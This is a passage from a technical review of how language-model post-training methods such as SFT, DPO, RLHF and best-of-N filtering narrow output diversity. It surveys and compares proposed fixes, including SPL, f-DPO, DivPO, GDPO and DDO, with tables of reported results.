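Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT model, which had already collapsed, rather than from the base model. It then recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. The 38% loss in the table therefore reflects both narrow training and the broader training that followed. Nobody knows how much variety the base model would have lost if trained on the broader data alone.

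The data also differed in ways other than the number of sources. Instruct's examples left out the reasoning and included requests to call other programs, and its preference pairs included longer conversations and judgements by a GPT model. Any of these differences could have affected diversity. Instruct's sources were also only relatively broad, since the three language models that the paper names among them are all from OpenAI. Karouzos and colleagues compared models that the Allen Institute had already trained, so they could not vary one feature of the data at a time.

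All 13 models belong to one family and have 7 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. Overlap between training and test data is a smaller concern because the six tasks with overlaps of 7 to 30% showed the same patterns as the rest.

### Changing the data on purpose

The same researchers had varied the training data directly a few months earlier. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B with SFT, DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and favours those that score above the group's average.

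In the main task, the researchers had human preferences about summaries of Reddit posts but wanted a model that could summarise news articles. An AI judge compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. To measure diversity, the researchers sampled sixteen summaries from the Llama models for each of 500 prompts, at a temperature of 1.

With Reddit data alone, preference training greatly reduced variety. The SFT model had an average embedding distance of 0.46 and won 36% of comparisons on news articles. DPO raised the win rate to 58% but cut the distance to 0.24. ORPO cut the distance to 0.32 without improving the win rate, which was 35%.

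These losses are much larger than those in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, where DPO lost 6% and ORPO lost nothing. One possible reason is that this SFT model was trained on human-written summaries, which gave it more variety to lose, but the tasks and base models also differed.

The researchers then had a larger model write summaries of the news articles. They labelled each one as better than the article's existing summary and used the results for both SFT and preference training. DPO's win rate on news rose from 58% to 79%, and SFT alone reached 83%, but embedding distance fell to 0.07 or 0.08 across the offline methods.

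One DPO model trained this way began its summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and football technology with the same words, "The article discusses", and went on to say what "the author" argues, describes or recommends. The model trained on Reddit data gave the three summaries quite different openings. An exact search found the repeated pattern in about 10% of summaries from models trained on the teacher's answers, close to the teacher's own 10.5%, and in about 0.2% of human summaries. Each summary read well by itself, so the repetition gave the AI judge no reason to lower its score.

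With the same teacher, reinforcement learning preserved more variety than the offline methods. Embedding distance was 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO, about three times that of the offline methods, and GRPO still won 80% of comparisons on news. The researchers credit training on the model's own samples and the KL penalty. The KL penalty is a doubtful explanation here, because it kept the model close to an SFT model that had itself learned the teacher's patterns.

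PPO was less dependable than GRPO. When PPO used only Reddit data, its win rate on Reddit posts fell to 44%, below the SFT model's 60%.

The teacher's data also had a larger effect than the choice of method on answers to cooking questions. SFT on an engineering forum won 60% of comparisons, and adding DPO with the forum's human preferences raised this to only 61%. Training on a teacher's answers to cooking questions raised both SFT and DPO to about 76%. The team measured diversity only for summaries, so it is unclear how much variety the cooking answers lost.

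### Why the studies blame different stages

The figures below are comparable only within a study, because the studies used different tasks and measures.

| Method | Helpfulness | Diversity | Model and study | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO after SFT | Better than SFT on familiar and new prompts | Much lower than SFT on summaries, no clear change on instructions | LLaMA 7B, Kirk and colleagues | No comparison with the base model |
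| PPO after SFT | Factuality 67%, against 68% for SFT | 1% below SFT | LLaMA 7B, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* | KL penalty kept PPO close to SFT |
| DPO after SFT | Factuality 76% | 6% below SFT | The same model and study | SFT imitated an RLHF model |
| KTO after SFT | Factuality 76% | 15% below SFT | The same model and study | SFT imitated an RLHF model |
| ORPO after SFT | Factuality 72% | 2% above SFT | The same model and study | Weak on unfamiliar safety prompts |
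| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | Not measured | 58% of the base model's | OLMo 2 7B, *I've Seen How This Goes* | Only the base model had no chat template |
| The same stages, two SFT teachers | 93% on school mathematics | 38% of the base model's | Olmo 3 7B Think, Karouzos and colleagues | Data not varied by experiment |
| The same stages, broader SFT data | 80% on school mathematics | 34% of the base model's | Olmo 3 7B Instruct, Karouzos and colleagues | SFT began from a collapsed model |
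| Reinforcement learning alone | 50–61% on school mathematics | 93% of the base model's | Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero, Karouzos and colleagues | Base model scored 56% |
| DPO on human preferences | Won 58% on news, against 36% for SFT | 48% below SFT | Llama 3.1 8B, Karouzos and colleagues | Trained on Reddit posts |
| DPO on a teacher's summaries | Won 79% on news | About 83% below SFT on human summaries | Llama 3.1 8B, Karouzos and colleagues | Teacher's patterns recur |
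| GRPO with a teacher's summaries | Won 80% on news | 46% below SFT on human summaries | Llama 3.1 8B, Karouzos and colleagues | Summaries only |

Much of the disagreement over which training stage reduces variety comes from the choice of baseline. A study that uses the SFT model as its baseline can only detect losses from later stages, so it attributes the loss to RLHF or DPO. Studies that use the base model often find that SFT removed more variety than the later stages did. The two findings are compatible, since RLHF can narrow an SFT model that has already lost much of its variety.

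The order of training also matters, because a stage that follows a severe collapse has little diversity left to remove. DPO therefore looked nearly harmless in Think and damaging in Instruct. Swapping the SFT data can change which stage appears to cause the collapse, even if DPO works the same way.

Results also depend on the task and the measure. Dang and colleagues tested reasoning problems with pass@k, which does not detect the loss of alternative correct answers. Embedding distance falls even when a model only stops making varied mistakes.

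Thennal D K and Hatzel found that a low sampling temperature can make SFT seem responsible for more of the loss of diversity, and DPO for less, because it reduces the diversity of the Olmo SFT model's outputs much more than that of the later versions. The Olmo 3 study sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so it may have overstated SFT's share of the loss. But temperature can't fully explain SFT's large share, because SFT also caused the largest loss in OLMo 2 at a temperature of 1.

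The experiment with news summaries is the strongest evidence that data matters independently of the method. Switching from human data to a teacher model's, while using DPO for both, cut embedding distance by about two-thirds. Switching from SFT to DPO on the same human Reddit summaries and preferences cut it by about half. A developer who replaces RLHF with DPO or SFT but trains on one teacher model's answers could therefore end up with a model that gives less varied answers than before.

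## Preference-learning objectives changed to keep diversity

Ordinary preference training does not reward variety. Each training step compares one answer with another, and at the strengths developers normally use, the KL penalty does little to preserve alternatives. Researchers have therefore changed the penalty, the way they choose preference pairs, or the weight of each pair in the loss. Most of these changes are small modifications of DPO. They make answers more varied but usually reduce their quality somewhat. Nearly all the evidence comes from small models and narrow tasks.

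### Splitting the KL penalty

The KL penalty is the difference between two quantities:

KL(p, ref) = cross-entropy(p, ref) − entropy(p)

The cross-entropy is high when the model writes answers that are unlikely under the reference model. RLHF uses the same coefficient, beta, for the cross-entropy penalty and for the entropy bonus that encourages variety. A developer who lowers beta so that the model can reach higher rewards therefore also weakens the entropy bonus.

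Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives the two terms separate weights:

J(p) = average reward + alpha × entropy(p) − beta × cross-entropy(p, ref)

The target distribution becomes

target(y) ∝ ref(y)^(beta/alpha) × exp( r(y) ÷ alpha )

which is the usual RLHF target when alpha equals beta. For two answers that are equally likely under the reference model, only alpha matters. If a share q of raters prefers the first answer, the target odds in its favour are q ÷ (1 − q) raised to the power 1/alpha:

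| Alpha | Majority's answer, raters split 55/45 | Majority's answer, raters split 80/20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (RLHF with beta at 0.1) | 88% | 99.9999% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 94% |
| 1 | 55% | 80% |

When raters split 80/20, standard training made the model almost certain to give the majority's answer. With alpha at 0.5, the model gives the minority's answer about 6% of the time, and with alpha at 1 it reproduces the raters' split, which Slocum and colleagues call proportional representation.

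SPL also makes rare good answers more likely. Under the RLHF target, a correct solution that is initially fifteen times as likely as another correct one stays fifteen times as likely. Under SPL, if alpha is twice beta, the exponent on the reference probability is one half, so the ratio falls to √15, or about 3.9.

The same flattening applies to bad answers, because entropy counts new mistakes and new solutions equally, and there are usually many more bad answers than good ones. In the earlier example, the reference model gave the common solution 30% of the time and the unusual one 2%. Suppose the other 68% consists of 68 different wrong answers with a probability of 1% each. With alpha and beta both at 0.1, the target gives the wrong answers a combined probability of about 0.01%. Raising alpha to 0.2 increases the unusual solution's share from 6% to 19%, but it also increases the wrong answers'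 combined share to about 6%.

Like RLHF, SPL has a version that needs no reinforcement learning:

SPL loss = −log σ( alpha × log( p(w) ÷ p(l) ) − beta × log( ref(w) ÷ ref(l) ) )

When alpha equals beta, this loss is the DPO loss. It has the same problem with single labels as DPO, and a larger alpha only makes the loss level off sooner.

The SPL target is also the DPO target with every answer's probability raised to the power beta/alpha and rescaled. A sampling temperature of alpha/beta would have the same effect if it applied to whole answers, so Slocum and colleagues call alpha/beta the global temperature. Ordinary temperature acts on each token separately, and its errors accumulate. If each token in a 200-token answer has a 0.1% chance of being nonsensical, about 82% of answers contain no nonsense. If a higher temperature raises that chance to 1%, only about 13% do. A global temperature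 keeps complete answers in the same order of probability, so the best one remains the most likely.

### Tests on chat, mathematics and calibration

To test SPL on chat, Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on a public dataset of human preferences. They kept beta at 0.1 and tried global temperatures from 1, which is ordinary DPO, to 11. They sampled sixteen answers to each of 500 prompts and plotted three measures of quality against three of diversity. SPL had a better trade-off than DPO sampled at a raised temperature in all nine combinations, and in six it also beat sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens.

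Their sample outputs illustrate the trade-off. Asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model twice wrote about a Dr Amelia and her ailing father. At a sampling temperature of 1.4, one of the DPO model's stories broke down into fragments of code. SPL at a global temperature of 2 varied the doctor, the relative and the situation, and its sentences stayed readable but were not always sensible. One story moved without explanation from an unconscious sister to an estranged brother.

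For mathematics, the researchers counted how often a model solved a problem at least once in a given number of tries. They used 200 problems from each of two collections and sorted them by difficulty.

| Problems | Tries | DPO | DPO, sampling temperature 1.1 | SPL, global temperature 1.1 | SPL, global temperature 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, medium | 1 | 9.0% | 6.1% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
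| School mathematics, medium | 128 | 85% | 80% | 81% | 74% |
| School mathematics, hard | 1 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| School mathematics, hard | 128 | 49% | 54% | 58% | 43% |
| Competition mathematics, hard | 128 | 28% | 31% | 29% | 32% |

SPL's advantage is limited to hard problems and many tries. With 128 tries, a model whose success rate on a problem falls from 10% to 5% still solves it at least once more than 99% of the time. But if its success rate on a very hard problem rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, its chance of solving it within 128 tries rises from 12% to 32%. DPO also wasted tries, since 30 to 40% of its 128 solutions were duplicates.

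The right setting is hard to predict. A global temperature of 1.2 gave the best result on hard competition problems but did worse than plain DPO on hard school problems. With min-p sampling, which drops tokens much less likely than the top one, DPO did best on the hard school problems and SPL did best on the hard competition problems. A better sampling rule may therefore provide much of SPL's benefit without retraining.

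The calibration results are more consistent. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right. On two multiple-choice tests, DPO made the model more overconfident than the SFT model it started from. SPL at higher global temperatures was better calibrated than either, with about the same accuracy as DPO.

Slocum and colleagues recommend a setting between DPO and proportional representation, because quality declined at high global temperatures. Noise in the raters' labels and the reference model's weaker influence may both contribute to the decline. At an alpha of 1 and a beta of 0.1, a thousandfold difference in reference probability shrinks to a factor of two, so fluent text has less of an advantage over clumsy text.

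In practice, SPL is a compromise that stays close to DPO. The global temperatures that did well were between 1.1 and 2, which means an alpha of 0.11 to 0.2. At those values, an 80/20 split among raters still becomes at least 99.9/0.1 in the model's outputs. At these settings, SPL therefore restores variety mainly where raters are almost evenly divided, as with synonyms or story openings, and does little to preserve a preference held by only 20% of them.

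### Changing the divergence

A developer can also keep a single penalty and measure distance from the reference model differently. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, generalised DPO to a family of distance measures called f-divergences. Write u for p(y) ÷ ref(y), the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. DPO scores an answer by beta × log u. Their method, f-DPO, replaces the logarithm with another function:

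- reverse KL (ordinary DPO): log u
- Jensen–Shannon divergence: log( 2u ÷ (1 + u) )
- forward KL: −1/u

The rest of the loss is the same. The substitution works for divergences whose penalty becomes infinitely steep as an answer's probability approaches zero. The best model then gives every answer some probability, and the constants that nobody can compute cancel, as they do in DPO.

Forward KL makes the loss level off much earlier than it does in DPO. Suppose training cuts the rejected answer's probability to a fiftieth of its starting value and leaves the preferred answer's unchanged. With beta at 0.1, DPO's gap is only 0.39 and its loss is 0.52, so training keeps widening the gap. Under forward KL, the gap is 0.1 × (50 − 1) = 4.9 and the loss is below 0.01. If raters split 80/20 between two answers that start out equally likely, the forward KL target is about 96.5/3.5. The Jensen–Shannon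 target still gives the majority's answer more than 99.9999%, because its function behaves like a logarithm when an answer's probability is a small fraction of its starting value.

The measurements follow the same pattern. The team trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on human preferences about dialogue and sampled 25 answers per prompt. Accuracy is how often the model correctly tells preferred answers from rejected ones, and guessing would score 50%.

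| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | Distinct word pairs (distinct-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Using Jensen–Shannon divergence changed the results little. Forward KL increased distinct-2 by 39%, but the model's accuracy advantage over guessing fell by three-quarters. Divergences between these two gave accuracies of 57 to 62%, in no consistent order, so some of the differences are probably noise. Accuracy on pairs is also only an indirect measure of the quality of the model's own answers. When GPT-4 compared generated answers, f-DPO did about as well as PPO with the same divergence, and sometimes clearly better.

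### Sampling in proportion to reward

GDPO (Kwon, Matsunaga and Kim, 2024) treats the language model as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a model trained to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. An answer with four times the reward should therefore appear four times as often. The flow is like water that enters at the prompt and divides at every possible next token. If the amount reaching each finished answer equals that answer's reward, a model that follows the branches in proportion to their flow will sample answers in the right proportions. Training penalises any mismatch in flow between neighbouring points in the network. GDPO derives the rewards from preference pairs and the reference model's probabilities, so it needs no separate reward model.

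On a dialogue dataset, GDPO's answers had an average embedding distance of 0.69, compared with 0.35 for DPO and 0.55 for SFT. GDPO won 44% of comparisons with the dataset's own answers, and DPO won 52%. Raising DPO's sampling temperature to 1.5 increased its embedding distance to only 0.51 and cut its win rate to 21%.

GDPO's win rate was very uncertain, with a standard error of 9 points. The method did poorly at summarising Reddit posts, where there is less room for different answers. Its lead in diversity depended on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 0.6, its distance was 0.42, hardly more than SFT's 0.40. The models were OPT models with at most 2.7 billion parameters, and were already old in 2024.

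### Preferring rare good answers

The developers of a preference dataset usually pair the best answer with the worst. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, leave the DPO loss alone and choose different pairs. For each prompt, their method (DivPO) works as follows:

1. Sample a pool of answers from the model.
2. Score every answer with a reward model.
3. Set a threshold, rho, as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest scores. Answers within rho of the top form the good group, and answers within rho of the bottom form the bad group.
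4. Take the rarest answer in the good group as the preferred one and the commonest answer in the bad group as the rejected one.
5. Train on the pair with the ordinary DPO loss.

Suppose explanations of the Moon landing score between 1 and 9, and rho is 25%. Every explanation that scores at least 7 is in the good group. If most of those open with the rocket and one that scores 7.2 opens with the trip home, DivPO selects the one that opens with the trip home, whereas the usual procedure selects the one that scored 9. At a rho of 0 the two procedures are identical, and at 50% every answer is in one group or the other.

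The researchers defined rarity by the model's own probability for the answer, by how often the answer's words appear in the pool, or by another language model's choice. They could build the pairs once, before training, or rebuild them from fresh samples at every step. With rebuilding, an answer that becomes common starts to lose comparisons, which pushes its probability back down. Ordinary online DPO instead reinforces narrowing, because the model trains on its own samples, which become less varied as it narrows.

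The first test asked Llama 3.1 8B for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format. The original model called the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. Every correctly formatted answer earned the same reward, so DivPO mostly compared rare valid answers with common valid ones. The team then generated 10,000 people with each model and counted distinct values as a share of the valid answers:

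| Model | Distinct values, average of three attributes | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 100% |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| DivPO, by word frequency | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| Online DivPO, by word frequency | 54.1% | 99.8% |

A reward model rated the people online DivPO generated slightly higher than online DPO's, and nearly all of them had the correct format, so the added variety came with almost no loss of quality. But this is about the easiest test of its kind, because training and evaluation used the same single prompt, and almost any combination of name, city and job is an acceptable answer.

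The second test had 1,000 new prompts, each asking for five words that could appear in a story with a given title. Quality could vary here, and the results show a trade-off between quality and diversity. The table shows the number of different words across sixteen answers, out of a possible 80, and each model's win rate against the original Llama, as judged by a reward model.

| Model | Different words | Win rate |
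|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 47.8 | – |
| SFT | 22.8 | 83% |
| DPO | 31.1 | 83.5% |
| DivPO, rho 10% | 34.3 | 84% |
| DivPO, rho 20% | 44.4 | 76% |
| DivPO, rho 30% | 54.3 | 68% |
| DivPO, rho 50% | 72.1 | 40% |

At a rho of 10%, DivPO used 10% more words than DPO and won as often, though its average reward was about 2% lower. The losses were larger at higher settings. Lanchantin and colleagues report a 74.6% increase in diversity at similar win rates, but that increase came at the 30% setting, where the average reward was 6.4% below DPO's and the win rate fell from 83.5% to 68%.

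In another test, the original Llama model wrote a paragraph-long story from each set of keywords. With keywords from the 30% setting, sixteen stories contained 15% more distinct words than with DPO's keywords, and their average reward was about 2% lower. Because the original model wrote these stories, they are limited evidence about the trained model's own fiction.

Because many diversity scores favour short texts, *Diverse, not Short* selects preference pairs for diversity and quality while keeping their lengths equal. Training on only 3,000 such pairs made the responses of Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 2 7B and 13B more varied on four creative tasks, while quality either fell slightly or improved. The 7B Olmo 2 model could also supply varied training examples for larger models.

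### Comparing groups of answers

Sometimes neither answer in a pair deserves to win. If a user asks for a random digit, 3 is no better than 5, but a model that always answers 7 is clearly worse than one that uses every digit. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, handle such cases by comparing groups of answers to one prompt. Their multi-sample DPO replaces each answer's score in the DPO loss with a group average:

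loss = −log σ( beta × average of log( p(y) ÷ ref(y) ) over the preferred group − beta × the same average over the rejected group )

Suppose the preferred group is 1, 4, 7 and 9, and the rejected group is 7, 7, 7 and 4. The digit 4 appears once in each, so its effects cancel. The digit 7 makes up a quarter of the preferred group and three-quarters of the rejected one, while 1 and 9 appear only in the preferred group. Training therefore lowers the probability of 7 and raises the probabilities of 1 and 9, an adjustment that no single comparison between digits could produce.

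The team trained Llama 3 8B on about 3,000 pairs of groups of numbers, with the preferred group drawn from an even distribution and the rejected group from an uneven one. They also used the method to vary the genres of stories and to reduce gender and racial bias in an image generator. Comparing groups shaped these group-level properties better than comparing single outputs did. However, someone has to define what a good group looks like, which is simple for random numbers but much harder for explanations of the Moon landing.

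### Giving unusual stories more weight

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, keep the existing preference pairs but change how much each one counts. They build an answer's deviation, or how much it differs from the other answers to the same prompt, into the losses of DPO and ORPO. Diversified DPO multiplies the ordinary DPO loss on each pair by the preferred answer's deviation. If a typical winning story has a deviation of 0.2 and an unusual one 0.8, the pair with the unusual story gets four times the weight in training.

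Because the weight depends on the preferred answer, the model learns most from stories that are both unusual and good. Unlike DivPO, the method needs no fresh samples. However, it can only change how much a comparison counts, so a good but unusual story that narrowly lost to a conventional one is still treated as the worse of the two.

According to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, the modified models wrote texts that were 23% more diverse, with quality scores 5% lower on a measure based on Reddit. Human testers supported these findings. Given the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You're king now," GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous new rulers. The stories from a modified Llama 3.1 8B included a dark fantasy about bear princes and a supernatural story set underwater.

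### Several routes to the same goal

Variety also matters for agents, models that carry out a task through a series of actions. An agent that knows only one way to buy a laptop charger online can't complete the purchase if that way fails. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to preserve several ways of completing a task in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*.

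Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO) starts from a successful attempt and returns to a decision partway through. A larger expert model proposes other actions at that point and plays each one out to see whether it succeeds. DDO then uses the DPO loss to compare a successful action with a failed one. For two successful actions, it sets target odds equal to the square root of the reference model's odds, so if the reference model favours one by 9 to 1, the target is 3 to 1. Unlike a single preference label, this target gives the loss a minimum at finite odds, where both actions keep some probability.

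The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on navigation tasks, puzzles with changeable rules, and simulated online shopping. All the methods learned from the same decisions. Coverage is the number of distinct successful strategies divided by the number of attempts.

| Method | Tasks solved | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| SFT (starting point) | 66% | 0.36 |
| DPO | 68% | 0.31 |
| DivPO-style pairs | 67–69% | 0.32–0.33 |
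| DDO | 76% | 0.40 |

DDO improved both columns, while choosing pairs as DivPO does gave almost the same results as DPO. On the navigation tasks, the researchers also replaced one action in a successful attempt with a different one, and the DDO model recovered 75% of the time, compared with 70% for the DPO model.

However, coverage rises automatically when an agent succeeds more often. Dividing average coverage by average success rate gives about 0.53 distinct strategies per success for DDO, 0.55 for SFT and 0.46 for DPO. By this rough measure, DDO kept the variety left after SFT but didn't add any. Raising the sampling temperature was also competitive with DDO on coverage. At a temperature of 1.5, DPO reached a coverage of 0.39 and still solved 67% of the tasks. DDO's clearer advantage is its success rate. DDO also requires an environment that can return exactly to an earlier state, which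 isn't possible with a real shop or a sent email.

### What the variety costs

The next table lists each method's gain in diversity and any loss in helpfulness, compared with ordinary DPO on the same task. The exception is diversified DPO, whose figures come from The Decoder. Because the measures differ, the table is more reliable for seeing whether a method loses helpfulness than for judging which method loses the least.

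| Method | Task and largest model | Diversity | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPL, global temperature 1.1 | Hard school mathematics, 7B | 58% solved in 128 tries, up from 49% | 1.2% solved in one try, down from 1.4% |
| f-DPO, forward KL | Dialogue, 2.8B | Distinct word pairs up 39% | Accuracy 54%, down from 67% |
| GDPO | Dialogue, 2.7B | Embedding distance up 95% | Win rate 44%, down from 52% |
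| Online DivPO | Random people, 8B | Distinct values 54%, up from 8.5% | Correct format 99.8%, down from 99.99% |
| DivPO, rho 10% | Story keywords, 8B | Different words up 10% | Win rate about the same, average reward down 2% |
| DivPO, rho 30% | Story keywords, 8B | Different words up 75% | Win rate 68%, down from 83.5% |
| Diversified DPO | Stories, 8B | Up 23% | Quality score down 5% |
| DDO | Agent tasks, 1.7B | Coverage 0.40, up from 0.31 | 76% solved, up from 68% |

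Most of the gains in variety with little or no measured loss of quality come from tasks where a program can recognise an acceptable answer. Any valid persona or completed purchase is good enough, so training can spread probability over the acceptable answers without making bad ones more likely. When a reward model judges degrees of quality, large gains in variety have come with lower scores. Small gains can still come with almost no loss, as with DivPO at its 10% setting. SPL is worse than DPO for a user who asks a mathematical question only once.

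The largest language model that any of these teams trained had 13 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer. None of the experiments shows how the same training affects a general assistant that must write stories, answer factual questions and follow precise instructions. The methods start from models that have been through SFT, and often full post-training. They can slow or reverse the narrowing caused by preference training, but only by finding alternatives among the answers those models still produce.

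### Unusual or merely odd

Training that rewards rarity can reward answers for being strange. A model trained with online DivPO generated 10,000 random people with about 6,500 different occupations. A sample of real people would surely include far more nurses, drivers and shop assistants. For this task, matching the population would be a more sensible aim than maximizing the number of distinct values.

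DivPO's story keywords show a similar tendency. For a story called "The Eyes of the World", eleven of DPO's sixteen keyword lists included "witness". DivPO's lists used nearly twice as many words in all, among them "perspicacious", "fathomless" and "ennui", and the reward model gave both sets the same average score. Stories written from DivPO's keywords for another title contain phrases such as "luminesce interventions" and "Echter harmonies". An automatic measure of diversity counts these as new words, but few readers would think they improve the stories. The quality threshold is supposed to exclude such text, so the method depends on how well the reward model judges quality.

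Methods meant to preserve diversity can produce variety only on the surface. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) examined two deeper features of stories, the emotional arc and the type of opening, and found that both still collapsed in models trained with these methods. Researchers usually judge such methods by wording and embeddings. A model's stories could therefore have different character names and settings but the same emotional arc.

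## Filtering and conditioning: using preference scores without reinforcement learning

Developers can use a reward model without reinforcement learning by having it pick the best of several answers, choose which answers the language model trains on, or label text as good or bad so that the language model learns the difference. Most of these methods need only sampling and the ordinary SFT loss, which makes them easier to run than PPO. They still favour high-scoring answers, and many rounds of filtering could in theory leave a model with a single answer.

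### Best-of-N sampling

In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The chance that at least one of N answers falls in the top fraction q by score is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With N = 16, the user gets an answer from the top 1% about 15% of the time. The user gets an answer from the lower half only if all 16 answers fall there, which happens about once in 65,000 prompts.

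Let F(y) be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than y. If no single answer is likely to come up twice among the N samples, then

best-of-N(y) ≈ N × ref(y) × F(y)^(N − 1)

F(y) is never more than 1, so selection makes an answer at most N times as likely. Even so, it removes a lot of variety. If a model has 1,000 equally likely answers with different scores, best-of-16 reduces the effective number of answers to about 121.

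*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-N gives the same distribution as the RLHF target when the reward is roughly log F(y) and the KL coefficient, beta, is 1/(N − 1). Here F(y) is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than y. For best-of-16, beta is about 0.067. This reward depends only on an answer's rank, and it penalizes bad answers more strongly than it separates good ones. Best-of-16 multiplies the odds of a 99th-percentile answer relative to a median answer by about 28,000, but relative to a 90th-percentile answer by only about four.

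Because best-of-N ignores the size of score gaps, it can also favor the top-scoring answers more strongly than RLHF does. In the earlier Moon example, the rocket opening scored only slightly higher than the other two and made up 40% of answers. If all answers with the same opening get the same score, best-of-N returns the rocket opening whenever at least one sample has it. This happens 87% of the time with four samples and 99.97% of the time with sixteen, compared with 87% for RLHF with beta at 0.1. Real scores vary among explanations with the same opening, so the other openings would sometimes win.

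Researchers often describe how far best-of-N moves from the original model with the formula

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

which gives about 1.8 for N = 16. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is an upper limit and not the exact value. It is accurate when every single answer is improbable, as long answers usually are. If a model has just two equally likely answers, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. In that example, a divergence of 0.69 means the model always gives the same answer, so a low KL divergence does not guarantee variety. The same paper shows that best-of-N can beat a single answer from the original model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 94% for N = 16.

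*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a variant of best-of-n that uses a temperature to control how strongly selection favours high scores. As the number of samples grows, the distribution of selected responses approaches the RLHF target, so a low temperature still narrows the range of responses.

Most measurements of diversity under best-of-N compare answers to different prompts. Kirk and colleagues found that best-of-16 summaries of different posts were about as varied as the SFT model's, or more so. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) tested best-of-2, a very mild form of selection, on a Llama model that hid a statistical watermark in its text. Across the whole dataset, the ratio of distinct words to total words rose from 0.100 to 0.103. The paper calls this the diversity that users actually experience, but someone who asks for several explanations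 of the Moon landing depends on per-input diversity.

### Training on the best answers

Best-of-16 takes about sixteen times as much computation as writing one answer. Filtered fine-tuning, also called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, moves that extra computation into training by running SFT on the selected answers. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 partly in this way, using labellers' ratings to select the answers.

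Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, repeat the process in rounds. The model writes K answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picks the best answer to each prompt, and SFT trains the model on those 2,048 answers. The updated model then writes the answers for the next round. The team started from a LLaMA 7B model already trained with SFT on human-preferred dialogue, and compared the result with PPO on 4,608 test prompts:

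| Model | Average reward | Distinct word pairs (distinct-2) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (starting point) | 0.77 | 0.250 | 145 |
| PPO | 2.08 | 0.262 | 128 |
| RAFT, K = 8, temperature 0.7 | 2.20 | 0.230 | 161 |
| RAFT, K = 8, temperature 1 | 2.14 | 0.263 | 146 |
| RAFT, K = 32, temperature 1 | 2.29 | 0.258 | 156 |

In 100 direct comparisons, people preferred the RAFT model's answer 66 times and the PPO model's 14 times. The comparison may be unfair to PPO, because memory limits forced the team to train only a small set of added weights with PPO, while RAFT updated the whole model.

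Sampling the training answers at a higher temperature made the model's outputs more varied and lowered the reward only slightly. Adding a KL penalty to the ranking lowered the reward but hardly changed diversity. However, all of these figures measure diversity across inputs, so they could fail to detect mode collapse.

Reinforced self-training (ReST) saves computation by reusing samples (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, 2023). The model writes a large set of answers in a "Grow" step, then trains on that set in several "Improve" steps before writing more (as described in *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite*, 2024).

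### Why repeated filtering narrows a model

Sessa and colleagues point out that taking the best of N answers from a best-of-N model is the same as taking the best of N² from the original model. Two rounds of best-of-16 therefore equal best-of-256, and three equal best-of-4,096. In the example with 1,000 equally likely answers, the effective number of answers falls to 121 after one round, 8 after two and about 1 after three.

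In practice, training narrows a model more slowly because SFT does not copy the selected distribution perfectly. RAFT ran for 10 to 12 rounds with K = 32, which in theory amounts to choosing the best of at least 10^15 answers. But each round trained the model only briefly, on a new batch of prompts, so it moved just part of the way toward the selected distribution.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that when a model retrains only on its own selected samples, its average reward rises and the variance of the reward shrinks to zero. The model could still give varied answers if they all shared the top score, but reward models rarely give exact ties, so in practice it would probably converge on a few.

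Ties are normal when the filter is a pass-or-fail check, as in *Beyond Human Data* (2023), which applies a version of ReST to mathematics and programming. In the earlier example of a common correct solution (30%) and an unusual one (2%), filtering should leave the same 94/6 split as RLHF, no matter how many rounds follow. But a small sample can miss the unusual solution altogether. If the developer draws sixteen answers and keeps one correct answer at random, the unusual solution enters the training data for about 6% of such problems. Keeping every correct answer raises that to 28%.

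### Ways to slow the narrowing

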